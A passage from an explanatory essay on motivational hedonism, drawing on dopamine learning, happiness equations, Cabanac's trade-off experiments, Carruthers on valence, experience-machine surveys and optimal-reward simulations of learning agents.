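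Dopamine also contributes to learning when there is no reward at all, such as learning that one neutral event follows another. This is the most important finding for whether pleasure-seeking is general, and Dudhabhate and Costa consider it one of the strongest challenges to the original account. It shows that brains learn what the world is like as well as what is good in it, and may use some of the same machinery for both. An animal such as a rat can learn the layout of a maze while exploring it without reward and use that knowledge later, so learning from reward is only one of the ways it becomes competent.

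### Why the choices are irregular

A learner with a value for each option still needs a rule for choosing between them. One common rule, called softmax, makes the better option more likely without making it certain. For two options A and B:

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*V*(A) − *V*(B))))

*P*(A) is the probability of choosing A, and *β* (beta) is the chooser's sensitivity to the difference in value. Suppose A is worth 1.0 and B is worth 0.6. At a sensitivity of 0, the chooser picks A 50% of the time. At 2 it picks A 69% of the time, and at 10 it picks A 98% of the time. People show this kind of noisy preference for what feels good.

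Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, fitted a rule of this form to the choices of 75 people. In each race, participants bet on one of two cars. They could see the prize for each car but had to learn from experience which car tended to win. They chose the car with the higher expected value (its chance of winning multiplied by the prize) 82% of the time when the same car was always more likely to win, and 73% of the time when the car more likely to win changed every 20 races.

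Some of the missed opportunities in such a task come from randomness in choosing, and others from wrong estimates of each option's value. The participants' average learning rate was 0.16 in the stable races and 0.47 in the changing ones. A high learning rate helps a person notice that the better car has changed, but it also makes them overreact when a good car loses by bad luck. Even someone who always chose the car they estimated to be better would then look erratic to an observer who knew the true odds.

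Some irregularity is useful. Suppose a diner's usual restaurant is reliably worth 0.6. Another restaurant is worth 1.0 on average, but the cook was ill on the diner's only visit and the meal was worth 0.2. A diner who always picks the higher estimate will never go back to correct the mistake. Occasional visits to the apparently worse restaurant would correct it, but would mean some worse meals if the first impression was accurate. Exploration is even more valuable when the world keeps changing, because accurate estimates go out of date.

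A learner needs to explore, but it can do so without randomness. One method, the upper confidence bound algorithm, adds a bonus to each option's estimated value, with larger bonuses for more uncertain estimates, and then picks the option with the highest total. This leads it to try neglected options. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested it on a simulated choice among ten options with fixed average payoffs. It collected about 4,876 points in 5,000 choices, compared with 4,384 for a learner that explored by choosing at random a tenth of the time. An agent that already knew all the payoffs would have no reason to explore. Random choice is therefore a way to explore that takes little memory or computation, and an agent with more of both could do without it.

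Noise in an agent's choices also doesn't reveal what the agent is seeking. The values in the softmax rule could be amounts of expected pleasure, a chess program's estimated chances of winning, or a doctor's estimates of how many patients each treatment would save. Given the same values and the same sensitivity, all of these agents would show the same pattern of choices. A doctor who picks the better treatment 69% of the time is unreliable, but this is no evidence that the doctor's own feelings are the goal.

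### A bacterium that climbs gradients

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* seeks food in this irregular way without a nervous system. It swims in a fairly straight line, called a run, then tumbles on the spot and sets off in a more or less random direction. In a uniform liquid, it tumbles about once a second. It is too small to steer by comparing the concentration of food at its two ends, so it compares the current concentration with that of a moment earlier.

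If the concentration is rising, the cell delays its next tumble. Atlas of Science's *how bacteria swim*, written by one of the researchers who tracked single cells in three dimensions in 1972, explains that runs in a good direction get longer, while runs in a bad direction stay about the same length. Any new direction may lead away from the food, but over many runs the cell drifts toward it.

Schultz and colleagues noticed that the bacterium's method resembles their formula. They describe a simple way of choosing actions, in which the animal continues what it is doing while the prediction error is positive and otherwise picks a new action at random. They call this a learned form of the bacterium's method, and report that it accounts for how bees forage among flowers with unpredictable amounts of nectar. The main difference is that bees learn which colours predict nectar, while the bacterium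 inherited receptors for the chemicals it responds to.

*E. coli* therefore has at least two of the parts of pleasure-seeking, an evaluating signal and noise. There is no good reason to think that it feels anything. If drifting toward better conditions were enough to show pleasure, the bacterium would qualify, and so would a simple machine that did the same thing with a light sensor and a motor.

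### What momentary happiness follows

People, unlike bacteria, can report how they feel while rewards come and go. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people make 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble, while lying in a brain scanner. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a cursor to show how happy they were at that moment. The equation that best described their answers was:

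Happiness(*t*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁ Σ *γ*^(*t*−*j*) CR(*j*) + *w*₂ Σ *γ*^(*t*−*j*) EV(*j*) + *w*₃ Σ *γ*^(*t*−*j*) RPE(*j*)

Each sum runs over all the choices *j* up to the present one, *t*. CR is the certain reward, if the person took it. EV is the expected value of the gamble, if they took that instead, and RPE is the reward prediction error when they learned the result. The weights *w*₁ to *w*₃ measure how strongly each affects happiness, and *w*₀ is the person's baseline. The forgetting factor *γ* makes older events count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a pound won five choices ago had about 8% of the effect of a pound won just now.

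Getting no money can be a disappointment or a relief, depending on what someone expected. Suppose *w*₂ is 3 and *w*₃ is 6, and someone takes an even gamble between £2 and nothing, with an expected value of £1. Winning changes their happiness by 3 × 1 + 6 × 1 = 9, and getting nothing changes it by 3 × 1 − 6 × 1 = −3. If the gamble is instead between nothing and losing £2, its expected value is −£1, and getting nothing changes their happiness by 3 × (−1) + 6 × 1 = +3.

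The participants started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but they were no happier at the end than at the beginning. They might have lost track of their winnings, so Rutledge and colleagues ran the task again with 22 people who could always see their total, and the equation still held. In another version they hid the results of half the gambles. A promising gamble made people happier even if they never learned how it turned out, so expectation affects happiness on its own. But once the result is known, a high expectation lowers happiness on balance, because the equation gives more weight to the prediction error than to the expectation.

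A smartphone game then extended the test to 18,420 unpaid players, who made over 200,000 ratings while playing for points. The pattern was the same even when the analysis used only each player's first rating after a choice. A preregistered replication in 2021, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, mostly confirmed the original results, according to FORRT's entry in a database of replications, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. The equation is thus well supported for small gambles over a few minutes, but it was not built to describe grief, friendship or satisfaction with life. In the scanner experiment, it explained about half of the variation in a typical person's ratings.

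In these gambles the participants knew the odds, so they had nothing to learn from the results. Blain and Rutledge used the car races to separate reward from learning. The size of each prize was random, so only the win or loss carried information about which car would win the next race. The participants' happiness followed the error in their predicted chance of winning more closely than the error in their predicted prize. In the stable races, they rated their happiness at about 64 out of 100 after wins and 35 after losses.

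Blain and Rutledge conclude that how people learn may affect their feelings more than the rewards they get. The title of their paper, which says that well-being depends on learning "and not reward", goes a little further than the evidence. People may enjoy winning a race for its own sake, whatever the prize. In the earlier gambles, errors also affected happiness even when people had nothing to learn from them.

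Happiness does not simply track the signal that drives learning, either. When the better car kept changing, people relied on fewer past races to choose their bets, but their happiness depended on as many past races as before. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum during the gambles predicted later happiness ratings, but Rutledge and colleagues found no significant evidence that the results affected happiness through this activity. They also cite an experiment in which a drug that raises dopamine did not change healthy volunteers' mood.

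All this fits Garson's suggestion that a single cause produces both the pleasure and the learning, but the equation would be the same if the pleasure itself caused some of the learning. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to change the pleasure without changing the error, or the reverse.

### What stops an animal from settling

In the learning loop, fading surprise does not make an animal move on, even if happiness depends heavily on surprise. When the crow has learned all about its bin, the prediction error is close to 0 but the bin's value is close to 1, so the crow keeps going back. A learner with a constant reward and no other needs would find one good place and stay there. For an animal to move on, something other than fading surprise has to change the reward itself.

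Satiety does this for bodily needs. Food is worth less to a full animal, just as salt was worth more to the salt-deprived rats. Dudhabhate and Costa report that making a particular reward less valuable immediately reduces the dopamine response to it. Satiety limits habits less dependably than it limits appetite. According to *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age*, a rodent overtrained to press a lever for food will keep pressing when it is full.

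Habituation, the weakening of a response to anything that happens repeatedly, also affects rewards that satisfy no bodily need. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* points out that, according to theories of reinforcement, repeating a reward strengthens the behaviour that produces it, whereas according to theories of habituation, repeating any stimulus weakens the response to it. Both can be true of the same reward at different times, as when a person plays a song repeatedly for a week and then cannot bear to hear it. Boredom goes further by making the present activity unpleasant, which gives the person a reason to try almost anything else.

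Dubey and colleagues used simulations to ask whether such restlessness could be useful. Their agents learned to find food on a grid, and the designers judged them by how much food they collected. But the agents learned from a different quantity, a private reward:

*f* = *w*₁*r* + *w*₂(*r* − *Q*) + *w*₃(*r* − *ρ*)

The first term is the food itself, *r*. The second compares it with *Q*, the value the agent had learned to expect from that action, and so represents habituation. The third compares it with a fixed aspiration level, *ρ* (rho). Setting a term's weight to 0 removes it, so the researchers could search for the combination of terms with which the agent collected the most food.

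On a small grid where the food stayed in one place, agents that learned from food alone collected 1,322 units on average, and agents that only compared food with an aspiration collected 2,097. The advantage came from exploration. With an aspiration of 0.95, each visit to an empty square counts as a loss of 0.95, so the agent comes to prefer squares it has not visited. An agent that learns from food alone values all empty squares at 0 until it first finds food, so it wanders among them at random.

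The difference was larger when the food moved every 1,250 steps. Agents that learned from food alone collected 840 units, agents with habituation alone 1,483, and agents with both habituation and an aspiration 2,846. An agent that learns from food alone and discounts by 0.99 per step comes to value the food square at 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. That value falls slowly after the food disappears, so the agent waits at the empty square. With both habituation and an aspiration, the value never rises much above 1, so the agent leaves to search after the first disappointments.

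The same terms could also do harm. On a larger grid, where finding food sent the agent back to the start, some agents with a fixed aspiration began to take long detours around the food because they had given the starting squares such low values. When ten options were nearly equally good, comparison lowered the agents' private reward without improving their results. When the payoffs kept changing, the agents that earned the most had an aspiration that rose at every step, but their private reward kept falling.

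As a simplifying assumption, Dubey and colleagues treat the private reward as the agent's happiness, and they describe the successful agents as moderately unhappy. This cannot show that any of the agents felt anything. The claim in *Frustration due to reward prediction error* that a reward-maximising agent can never be satisfied also depends on how the agent is designed. According to the chapter, a programmer could tell the agent to stop after a certain amount of reward. Thirst works much like that in animals.

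Dubey and colleagues also chose to simulate simple learners, which had no model of their world and could not plan, to see whether private rewards could make up for those weaknesses. On the ten options with fixed payoffs, the algorithm that tracked its own uncertainty scored 4,876 points without any dissatisfaction, while the best agent with a changing aspiration scored 4,796. The algorithm did worse than the comparing agents after the payoffs suddenly changed, but its standard version assumes fixed payoffs. Restlessness is therefore a good solution for simple learners in a changing world, but an agent that can represent what it doesn't know has other reasons to try other options.

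## Whether human choices aim at pleasure

People can imagine how a choice will turn out before they make it, and what they imagine often pleases or displeases them. This pleasure can help cause a choice, and the pleasure they expect to feel later can also be the choice's aim. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to visit a friend in hospital. She pictures her friend's face as she walks in, the thought pleases her, and she goes. The pleasant thought helped cause her choice, but what she wants is for her friend to be less lonely. Ben makes the same visit because he wants to feel good about himself afterwards.

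If a pill gave people the good feeling of a visit and prevented any guilt about staying at home, Ben could take it and skip the visit, but Ana would still have her reason to go. Motivational hedonism implies that everyone is ultimately like Ben. The view that people always choose the option they find most pleasant to think about is compatible with many people being like Ana.

### Butler's objection

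Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, made a famous objection to hedonism in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He argued that when people enjoy getting something, the enjoyment depends on an earlier desire for the thing itself, so it doesn't show that they wanted enjoyment all along. A hungry person enjoys eating food but not swallowing a stone, because the person already has an appetite for food and none for stones.

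The satisfaction a person feels after a choice is poor evidence that they were pursuing satisfaction, so a common argument for hedonism fails. A parent who is overjoyed when a sick child recovers may have wanted the recovery for its own sake, and we would expect joy in that case too.

Butler's argument does not refute hedonism itself. As the philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out in 1992, a person might want food only because they want pleasure and believe that food will provide it. They would still want the food before enjoying it, but only as a means to pleasure. Butler's premise also has exceptions. Newborn babies respond happily to their first taste of sugar, which they cannot have wanted beforehand, and the smell of lilac can please someone who was thinking about something else.

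### Pleasure as a common scale

A better argument for hedonism starts from a practical problem. A tired walker with cold hands has to weigh rest against warmth, and the brain must compare the two somehow. The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that it compares them by pleasure. According to Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure: The Common Currency*, people add up the pleasures and displeasures of each course of action and take the one with the highest total. They will therefore accept something unpleasant that lowers one feeling from *B* to *b*, for the sake of something that raises another from *a* to *A*, when:

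*A* + *b* > *a* + *B*

Suppose a hot drink would raise someone's enjoyment from 2 to 7, but fetching it in the rain would lower their comfort from 0 to −3. Going out gives a total of 7 − 3 = 4 and staying in gives 2 + 0 = 2, so they go out.

Cabanac asked participants to rate their pleasure in some sessions and to make choices in others, so that pleasure was not simply defined as whatever people choose. In one experiment, participants tasted 25 mixtures of sweet and sour, then mixed their own, and their favourites fell where their earlier pleasure ratings had the highest sum. In another, participants walked on a treadmill in swimsuits and chose cold air when the experimenters set a steep slope and mild air when they set a level one. These choices also matched the summed ratings.

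The most precise test measured how long people would play a video game in a room that was getting colder. In one session, 12 people played the game for an hour and rated their enjoyment every five minutes. In another, they rated their comfort as the room cooled from 25 °C to 7 °C. In the third, they played while the room cooled and could leave whenever they liked. Leaving would end both the fun and the cold, so Cabanac predicted that each person would leave when their earlier ratings of enjoyment and comfort added up to zero. The predicted times ranged from about five minutes to over an hour, and their correlation with the actual times was 0.98. People typically stayed three to five minutes longer than predicted, which Cabanac attributes to the time they took to decide. Heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature did not predict when they left.

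The experiments with money are less direct. In *Money versus pain*, Cabanac (1986) paid ten men to hold a sitting position against a wall without a seat. Their thighs began to hurt after about 15 seconds, and the pain rose steadily. The lowest rate of pay was 0.2 French francs per 20 seconds, and each higher rate was 2.5 times the previous one. The time the men endured rose with the logarithm of the pay, so each 2.5-fold raise added roughly the same amount of time. Cabanac assumes that they stopped when the pain outweighed the pleasure of the money they expected. But he measured only the pain, so the result shows that people trade pain for money but doesn't show that they compare the two by pleasure.

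Cabanac's work on animals has the same gap. Rats that had ordinary food in a warm shelter ran 16 metres through a windy maze at −15 °C to reach tastier food. They made short trips, hurried back to warm up, and sometimes got frostbite. When the food was less tasty, they made only one or two trips. Cabanac concludes that the rats added the pleasure of the food to the displeasure of the cold, but he inferred their pleasure from the trips themselves. Rats can want food more without liking it more, so the trips alone cannot establish his conclusion. Temperature itself can increase wanting without increasing liking. *Hypothalamic Cooling Elicits Eating* reports that cooling the hypothalamus made rats eat without changing their facial reactions to tastes.

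The video-game experiment remains good evidence that people compare some unlike things by how each one feels. But it was small, and it concerned feelings people had while choosing rather than feelings they expected to have later. People can also use feelings to compare options without making those feelings their goal, just as a shopper can use prices to compare bread with soap but want the bread and soap themselves.

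### Carruthers on what pleasure is about

Carruthers accepts that people compare options by pleasure and still rejects hedonism. In a 2024 summary of his book *Human Motives*, Carruthers describes a new, scientifically grounded hedonism that he takes seriously. If people settle every decision by comparing pleasure and displeasure, then someone who saves a life seems to do it because they expect to feel good afterwards, or bad if they do nothing. The argument can be set out in steps:

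1. When people consider an option, they imagine it, and the thought has positive or negative valence.
2. Other things being equal, they choose the option with the best valence.
3. If valence is an intrinsic quality of experience, they are choosing for the sake of how their own experience feels.
4. If valence represents the imagined outcome as good or bad, they are choosing what seems good to them, which may be another person's survival.

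Carruthers denies that valence is an intrinsic quality and takes the fourth step instead of the third. On his view, the pleasant taste of a strawberry represents the strawberry as good, and the pleasant thought of saving a life represents saving it as good. A rescuer then acts because the rescue seems valuable, and may not care how it will feel.

Goodness here means adaptive value, roughly how much something helps an organism and its relatives to survive and reproduce. People who taste a strawberry find it more or less good without thinking about reproduction, just as they can see that one crowd is bigger than another without counting. Valence can still be right or wrong about adaptive value. Someone who eats chicken salad and is sick that night may find chicken disgusting for weeks. If a virus caused the illness, the disgust misrepresents the chicken. According to Carruthers, writing about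 his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, desires can therefore be correct or incorrect, much as beliefs can.

Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, compares this theory with one on which valence is a command, "more of this experience" or "less of this experience". If valence is the basis of all decisions, the command theory implies a form of hedonism, because every choice then aims to bring about or prevent some experience of the chooser's own. Carruthers has three main arguments against it:

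- The commands do no work. When an apple tastes better than expected, the brain raises its stored value for apples, and this explains the learning without any command.
- Valence signals are in the wrong place. Researchers find them mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, the ventral striatum, the amygdala and the insula, whereas a command to act should involve regions that plan actions or maintain goals.
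- Unpleasant things hold people's attention. If the horror of a road accident were a command to have less of the experience, people should look away, yet many stare.

The first argument is more persuasive than the other two, because a signal's location in the brain doesn't settle what the signal is about, and people who stare at an accident may feel the command but give in to a stronger curiosity. None of the three arguments works against hedonists who think pleasure is simply a felt quality, with no command attached.

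That hedonist still has a problem with the third step, because being moved by a feeling is different from acting to get or prolong one, whatever feelings turn out to be. If pleasure is an intrinsic quality and Ana's thought of her friend's face has it, the quality moves her to go. But she isn't trying to obtain it, because she already has it while she sits at home thinking. To make her a hedonist, we would have to add that she visits in order to prolong the quality or feel it again. The command theory includes this addition, but the claim that pleasure is an intrinsic quality does not.

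The fourth step doesn't rule out choices that aim at pleasure. Ben imagines his own warm glow, and on Carruthers's theory his pleasure at the thought represents that glow as good, so he visits the hospital for the sake of a feeling. The theory allows for altruism, but we can't infer from it how many people are like Ana. That depends on what people imagine when they choose, and on what they do when they can have either the feeling or the event but not both.

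The first two steps are also less general than they seem. *On Valence* asserts them most firmly for intuitive decisions, and the games of solitaire that Carruthers himself plays without wanting to are an exception to both.

### Choosing against predicted happiness

If people aim at pleasure, they should choose what they think will make them happier. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 Americans about imaginary choices. They were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 that allowed six. Most participants said which job they would take and which would give them a happier life, but some answered only one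 of these questions.

The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average. When they differed, it was usually in the same direction. The table gives results for the students, excluding those who expected no difference in happiness.

| First option or second option | Expected to be happier with the first, chose the second | Expected to be happier with the second, chose the first |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income | 23% | 1% |
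| Following an interest or a practical career | 35% | 3% |
| A sociable college or a selective one | 22% | 3% |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 12% | 5% |
| An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |

In all seven choices that involved money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Careless answers would have produced differences in both directions, as they did for the fruit.

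Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect 11 other aspects of their lives. Predicted happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in their choices, the other aspects together explained 21%, and all 12 combined explained 41%. A one-point rise in predicted happiness went with a rise of 0.46 points on the six-point choice scale, compared with 0.12 for a sense of purpose and 0.08 each for control over one's life and the family's happiness. These other effects remained when the researchers corrected for measurement error, using 230 students who took the survey twice.

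Happiness was therefore by far the best single predictor of choice, but other things mattered too. Agreement between the two answers is also weaker evidence for hedonism than it seems, because someone who wants a job for its own sake will usually expect to be happier if they get it, as Butler's point implies.

The wording of the question also matters. In Denver, answers about choice and well-being disagreed 11% of the time when researchers asked about life satisfaction, but 17% of the time when they asked about feeling happier during a typical week. Feeling happier is closer to pleasure, but it predicted choice less well. A person can be satisfied with a demanding career that makes most weeks unpleasant.

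Imaginary choices may differ from real ones, so the researchers later studied a decision with lasting consequences. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues surveyed 561 American medical students shortly after they had ranked hospital training posts. The students traded off features such as prestige differently when ranking posts than when predicting their own well-being. Again, their choices were closer to their predictions of life satisfaction than to their predictions of happiness.

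These results count against the idea that people always choose what they expect to make them happiest, but people may still choose the option they find most pleasant to think about. For example, a student may be thrilled by the thought of a prestigious career while expecting to be less happy in it.

### Mood and what people do next

Another problem for hedonism is that people do everyday things that seem unpleasant, such as washing dishes and standing in queues. Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues investigated this in *Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities* (2016), using a French-language smartphone app that asked people at random times what they were doing and how they felt on a scale from 0 to 100. They analysed 245,006 questionnaires from 28,212 volunteers, whose average age was 28.

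When people were in a worse mood, they were more likely to be doing something pleasant a few hours later, and when they were in a better mood, they were more likely to be doing chores. If someone's mood was ten points lower on a 100-point scale, their odds of doing sport next were 13% higher, and their odds of being out in nature were 9% higher. If it was ten points higher, their odds of working rose by 5% and of doing housework by 4%. These effects add up over larger differences in mood. On a Sunday afternoon, an average person who had felt very bad that morning (10 out of 100) had a 4.3% chance of going for a walk in nature, compared with 2.1% for someone who had felt very good (90 out of 100). Their chances of cleaning the home were 4.4% and 5.6%, respectively.

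Taquet and colleagues call this "hedonic flexibility". On their interpretation, people look for quick pleasure when they feel bad, and use good moods to get through unpleasant tasks that may benefit them later. If so, pleasure is one goal among several, and its priority depends on how a person already feels.

The statistical model makes this interpretation doubtful. To predict an activity, it used a person's mood both before and after:

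log-odds of activity = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × mood before + *β*₂ × mood after + other terms

The two mood terms can be rewritten as:

(*β*₁ + *β*₂) × mood after − *β*₁ × (mood after − mood before)

So once the model takes account of later mood, *β*₁ also measures the change in mood. Suppose two people both report a mood of 70 in the evening, after 50 and 90 at lunchtime. Sport improves people's mood, so the one who went from 50 to 70 is more likely to have done some sport. The model would then link sport with a bad mood at lunchtime even if mood had no influence on who did sport. It would also link housework with an earlier good mood, because housework lowers mood. Taquet and colleagues checked that the model fitted worse without the earlier mood, but that would also happen if mood had no influence on what people chose to do.

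This difficulty arose in a later study from the same group. *Savoring the present* summarises such findings as showing that people seek pleasant company when they feel bad and prefer solitude or less pleasant company when they feel good. Timon Elmer objected to the use of later or average mood in the model. In their reply, *Happiness and Social Behavior* (2021), Quoidbach and Taquet accept that including either one makes the earlier mood capture the change in mood, and they offer this as one explanation of the disputed results. Their other explanation is that reports several hours apart cannot isolate a brief effect of happiness. Hedonic flexibility remains a plausible idea with weak support until someone changes people's moods experimentally and records what they do next.

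Studies show that people sometimes want to feel bad. In 2008 Maya Tamir, Christopher Mitchell and James Gross told some participants that they were about to play a confrontational computer game. Unlike participants who expected a peaceful game, they preferred music and memories that would make them angry. Anger also improved performance in the confrontational game. In 2009 Michaela Riediger and colleagues used mobile phones to survey 378 people aged 14 to 86 during their daily lives, and found that teenagers most often wanted to keep or strengthen a bad mood, or to dampen a good one.

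People therefore don't always seek the most pleasant mood. A hedonist can reply that the players accepted anger because they expected to enjoy winning, much as Cabanac's participants accepted cold to play a game. That reply is harder to apply to a teenager who puts on sad music after a breakup and wants to stay sad, though the teenager may find some comfort in it.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a more radical test in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel or falling in love, while in fact they are connected to it and doing nothing. In a later version, people connect for life and forget that they did. Philosophers mostly use the machine to test whether pleasure is the only thing good for a person. *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy,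 notes that it is also a possible counterexample to motivational hedonism, since people who wanted only pleasure should connect.

Most people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students in New Zealand (84%) preferred reality when given Nozick's original scenario. In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 71% of participants preferred reality.

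Many people refuse for reasons other than a considered preference for reality over pleasure. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's survey ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Some might also have refused only because they preferred the life they knew. To test this, Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario in 2010. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life in such a machine, then asked whether they would like to leave it.

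In the version that critics of Nozick often cite, only 3 of 24 students (13%) chose reality, but their real life was in a maximum-security prison, which gave them a good reason other than familiarity to stay in the machine. Other versions are more informative. Students were no more likely to choose reality when told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco than when told nothing about their real life. When De Brigard told students that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, 59% chose to stay. Basil Smith found that 71% chose to stay in a similar test with a more varied sample from two countries.

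De Brigard attributes these answers to status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for keeping things as they are. He later added, in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), that risk aversion may also play a part. Smith objects that people who left the machine would lose their friends and home, and that wanting to keep them is perfectly rational.

*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) breaks down the results of Weijers's attempt to remove the bias in stages. Clearing up distractions in Nozick's story raised acceptance of the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking respondents what a stranger should do, rather than what they would do, raised it by another 12. Saying that the stranger had already spent half of his life in the machine, so that neither option was more familiar, added 12 more, which is less than a third of the total change. In this final version, 55% favoured the machine. Weijers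 had found the same 12-point effect of familiarity in an earlier survey of 217 students.

Weijers then used online samples in the United States to test Smith's suggestion about relationships. In a cleaned-up version of Nozick's scenario, 42% of 140 people thought it best to connect. This rose to 68% of 101 people in a second version, where all their friends and family had already connected to their own machines, so staying in reality would no longer keep participants with them. Much of the apparent attachment to reality seems to be attachment to particular people.

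A good survey for testing a theory of what makes life go well should remove these influences as distortions, but some of them are evidence about motivational hedonism. In an earlier study by Guido Löhr, one philosopher explained a refusal by saying "I cannot ignore my husband and son." This breaks the rules of Nozick's thought experiment, but it is the kind of answer someone with motives other than pleasure would give. Even status quo bias doesn't help the motivational hedonist much, because a person who turns down a lifetime of greater pleasure just to keep things as they are is not maximising pleasure.

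People show the same attachment in more ordinary choices. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between happier lives and physically healthier ones. Happier people were more likely to choose the happier life, and healthier people the healthier one.

The cleaner surveys are worse evidence about motives in one respect, because they ask what would be best for someone, and people don't always want what they think is best for them. They are also hypothetical, and people might choose differently if offered a real machine. Answers depend heavily on the details of the story. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that produces the pleasure but leaves the person in the real world, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. Apparently, many people would accept pleasure without its usual causes if they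 didn't have to give up the real world.

A hedonist can still say that people refuse the machine because the thought of connecting upsets them now. That could be true of nearly everyone who refused. But they know the distress would be brief and the pleasure would last a lifetime, so an unpleasant thought would have moved them, like Ana, to protect something other than their own future pleasure.

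## Why evolution might build animals that seek pleasure

Pleasure is not people's only aim, but they often choose what they expect to make them happy. Natural selection may explain why feelings have so much influence. It favours animals that leave more descendants, but no animal can learn from how many it leaves, because that depends on events long after its choices. A thrush that finds an unfamiliar berry needs guidance within minutes, and it can get this from sweetness, bitterness or nausea. These sensations tended to go with living longer or dying sooner among its ancestors.

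In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) rewarded simulated animals directly for the survival and reproduction of their genes. They point out that this works only in a simulation, where programmers can supply the reward from outside the animal. A real animal has to produce its own reward signals from what its senses and organs detect.

Some behaviour does not need such signals. A newly hatched turtle crawls toward the sea without having learned to. But inherited responses are little use when food and danger turn up in different places in each generation. An animal that learns where they are needs some way to tell good results from bad ones.

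Animals can learn part of this evaluation too. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes an experiment in which rats learned that a cue preceded sugar water. They kept working for the cue even after the experimenters had paired the sugar water with sickness, so Rigoli concludes that they had come to value the cue for its own sake. But something must also guide this learning, so at least one standard of good and bad must be inborn. The inborn standards in people include judging food good and painful injury bad. Rigoli adds a liking for company and novelty, because very young children seek both even when they get no other benefit.

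### The optimal reward problem

Which events should a learner find rewarding if it is to have the most offspring? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this question, the optimal reward problem, into a calculation:

best *r* = arg max E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *r* is a reward function, which assigns a reward to each situation. The learner's whole life is *h*, and *F* is its fitness, or reproductive success. The formula picks the reward function whose learners have the highest fitness on average. Singh and colleagues found it by trial:

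1. Pick a reward function.
2. Put a learner that knows nothing into a randomly chosen environment.
3. Let it spend its life learning to get as much reward as it can.
4. Measure its fitness, ignoring how much reward it got.
5. Repeat in many environments, take the average, and compare it with the averages for other reward functions.

One obvious way to design an animal's rewards is to reward exactly the events that raise its fitness. In the first simulation, the animal lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one whenever it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but the animal could not eat while it was thirsty.

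Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Many did better than the best function based only on fitness, and all of these better functions penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, with a reward of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry. When the penalty was much larger, the animals avoided thirst but ate too little. The value of water was the same in every environment, so the reward function could include it from birth. The positions of the food and water varied, so each animal had to learn them.

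In another simulation, the food was in boxes, and an animal had to open a box and eat the food at once, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the animal's life. The best reward function made opening a box slightly less bad than other hungry moments, so the animals practised opening boxes when there was nothing to eat. When food appeared, they had already learned to open boxes, while animals rewarded only for eating still had to learn that boxes contained food. Singh and colleagues compare this practice to play, which young animals seem to enjoy long before it is useful.

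The largest difference appears in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm that it could see only when standing on it. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird's model of the world did not record which corridors it had just searched, and the bird kept expecting food where it had found food before.

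When only eating was rewarding, the bird got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function gave a little weight to eating and much more to doing things the bird had not done recently. With that function, the bird ate 408.7 worms.

This reward for novelty made up for a poor memory. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how much such benefits depend on an agent's limits. They let the bird see the worm but restricted how many moves ahead it could plan. The extra reward helped birds that could plan only a few moves ahead. Once a bird could plan eight moves ahead, far enough to reach the worm from anywhere on the grid, rewarding it only for eating worked just as well. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate reward.

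Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about people. Someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by valuing only descendants. Valuing food and sex in themselves has an evolutionary advantage only because people lack that understanding. All real animals lack it too, so we should expect any animal that can learn to find more immediate goals, such as food and sex, rewarding in themselves. This argument doesn't extend to every possible agent, although even someone with full understanding would still rank outcomes.

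The best reward function also changes over time. Abrantes and colleagues note that when other animals evolve, the behaviour that leads to reproductive success changes too, so inherited rewards never settle at a fixed optimum. For example, the human taste for fat, sugar and salt presumably helped people when such food was scarce, but Sizer calls it "now dangerous".

### Evolved evaluation in simulated animals

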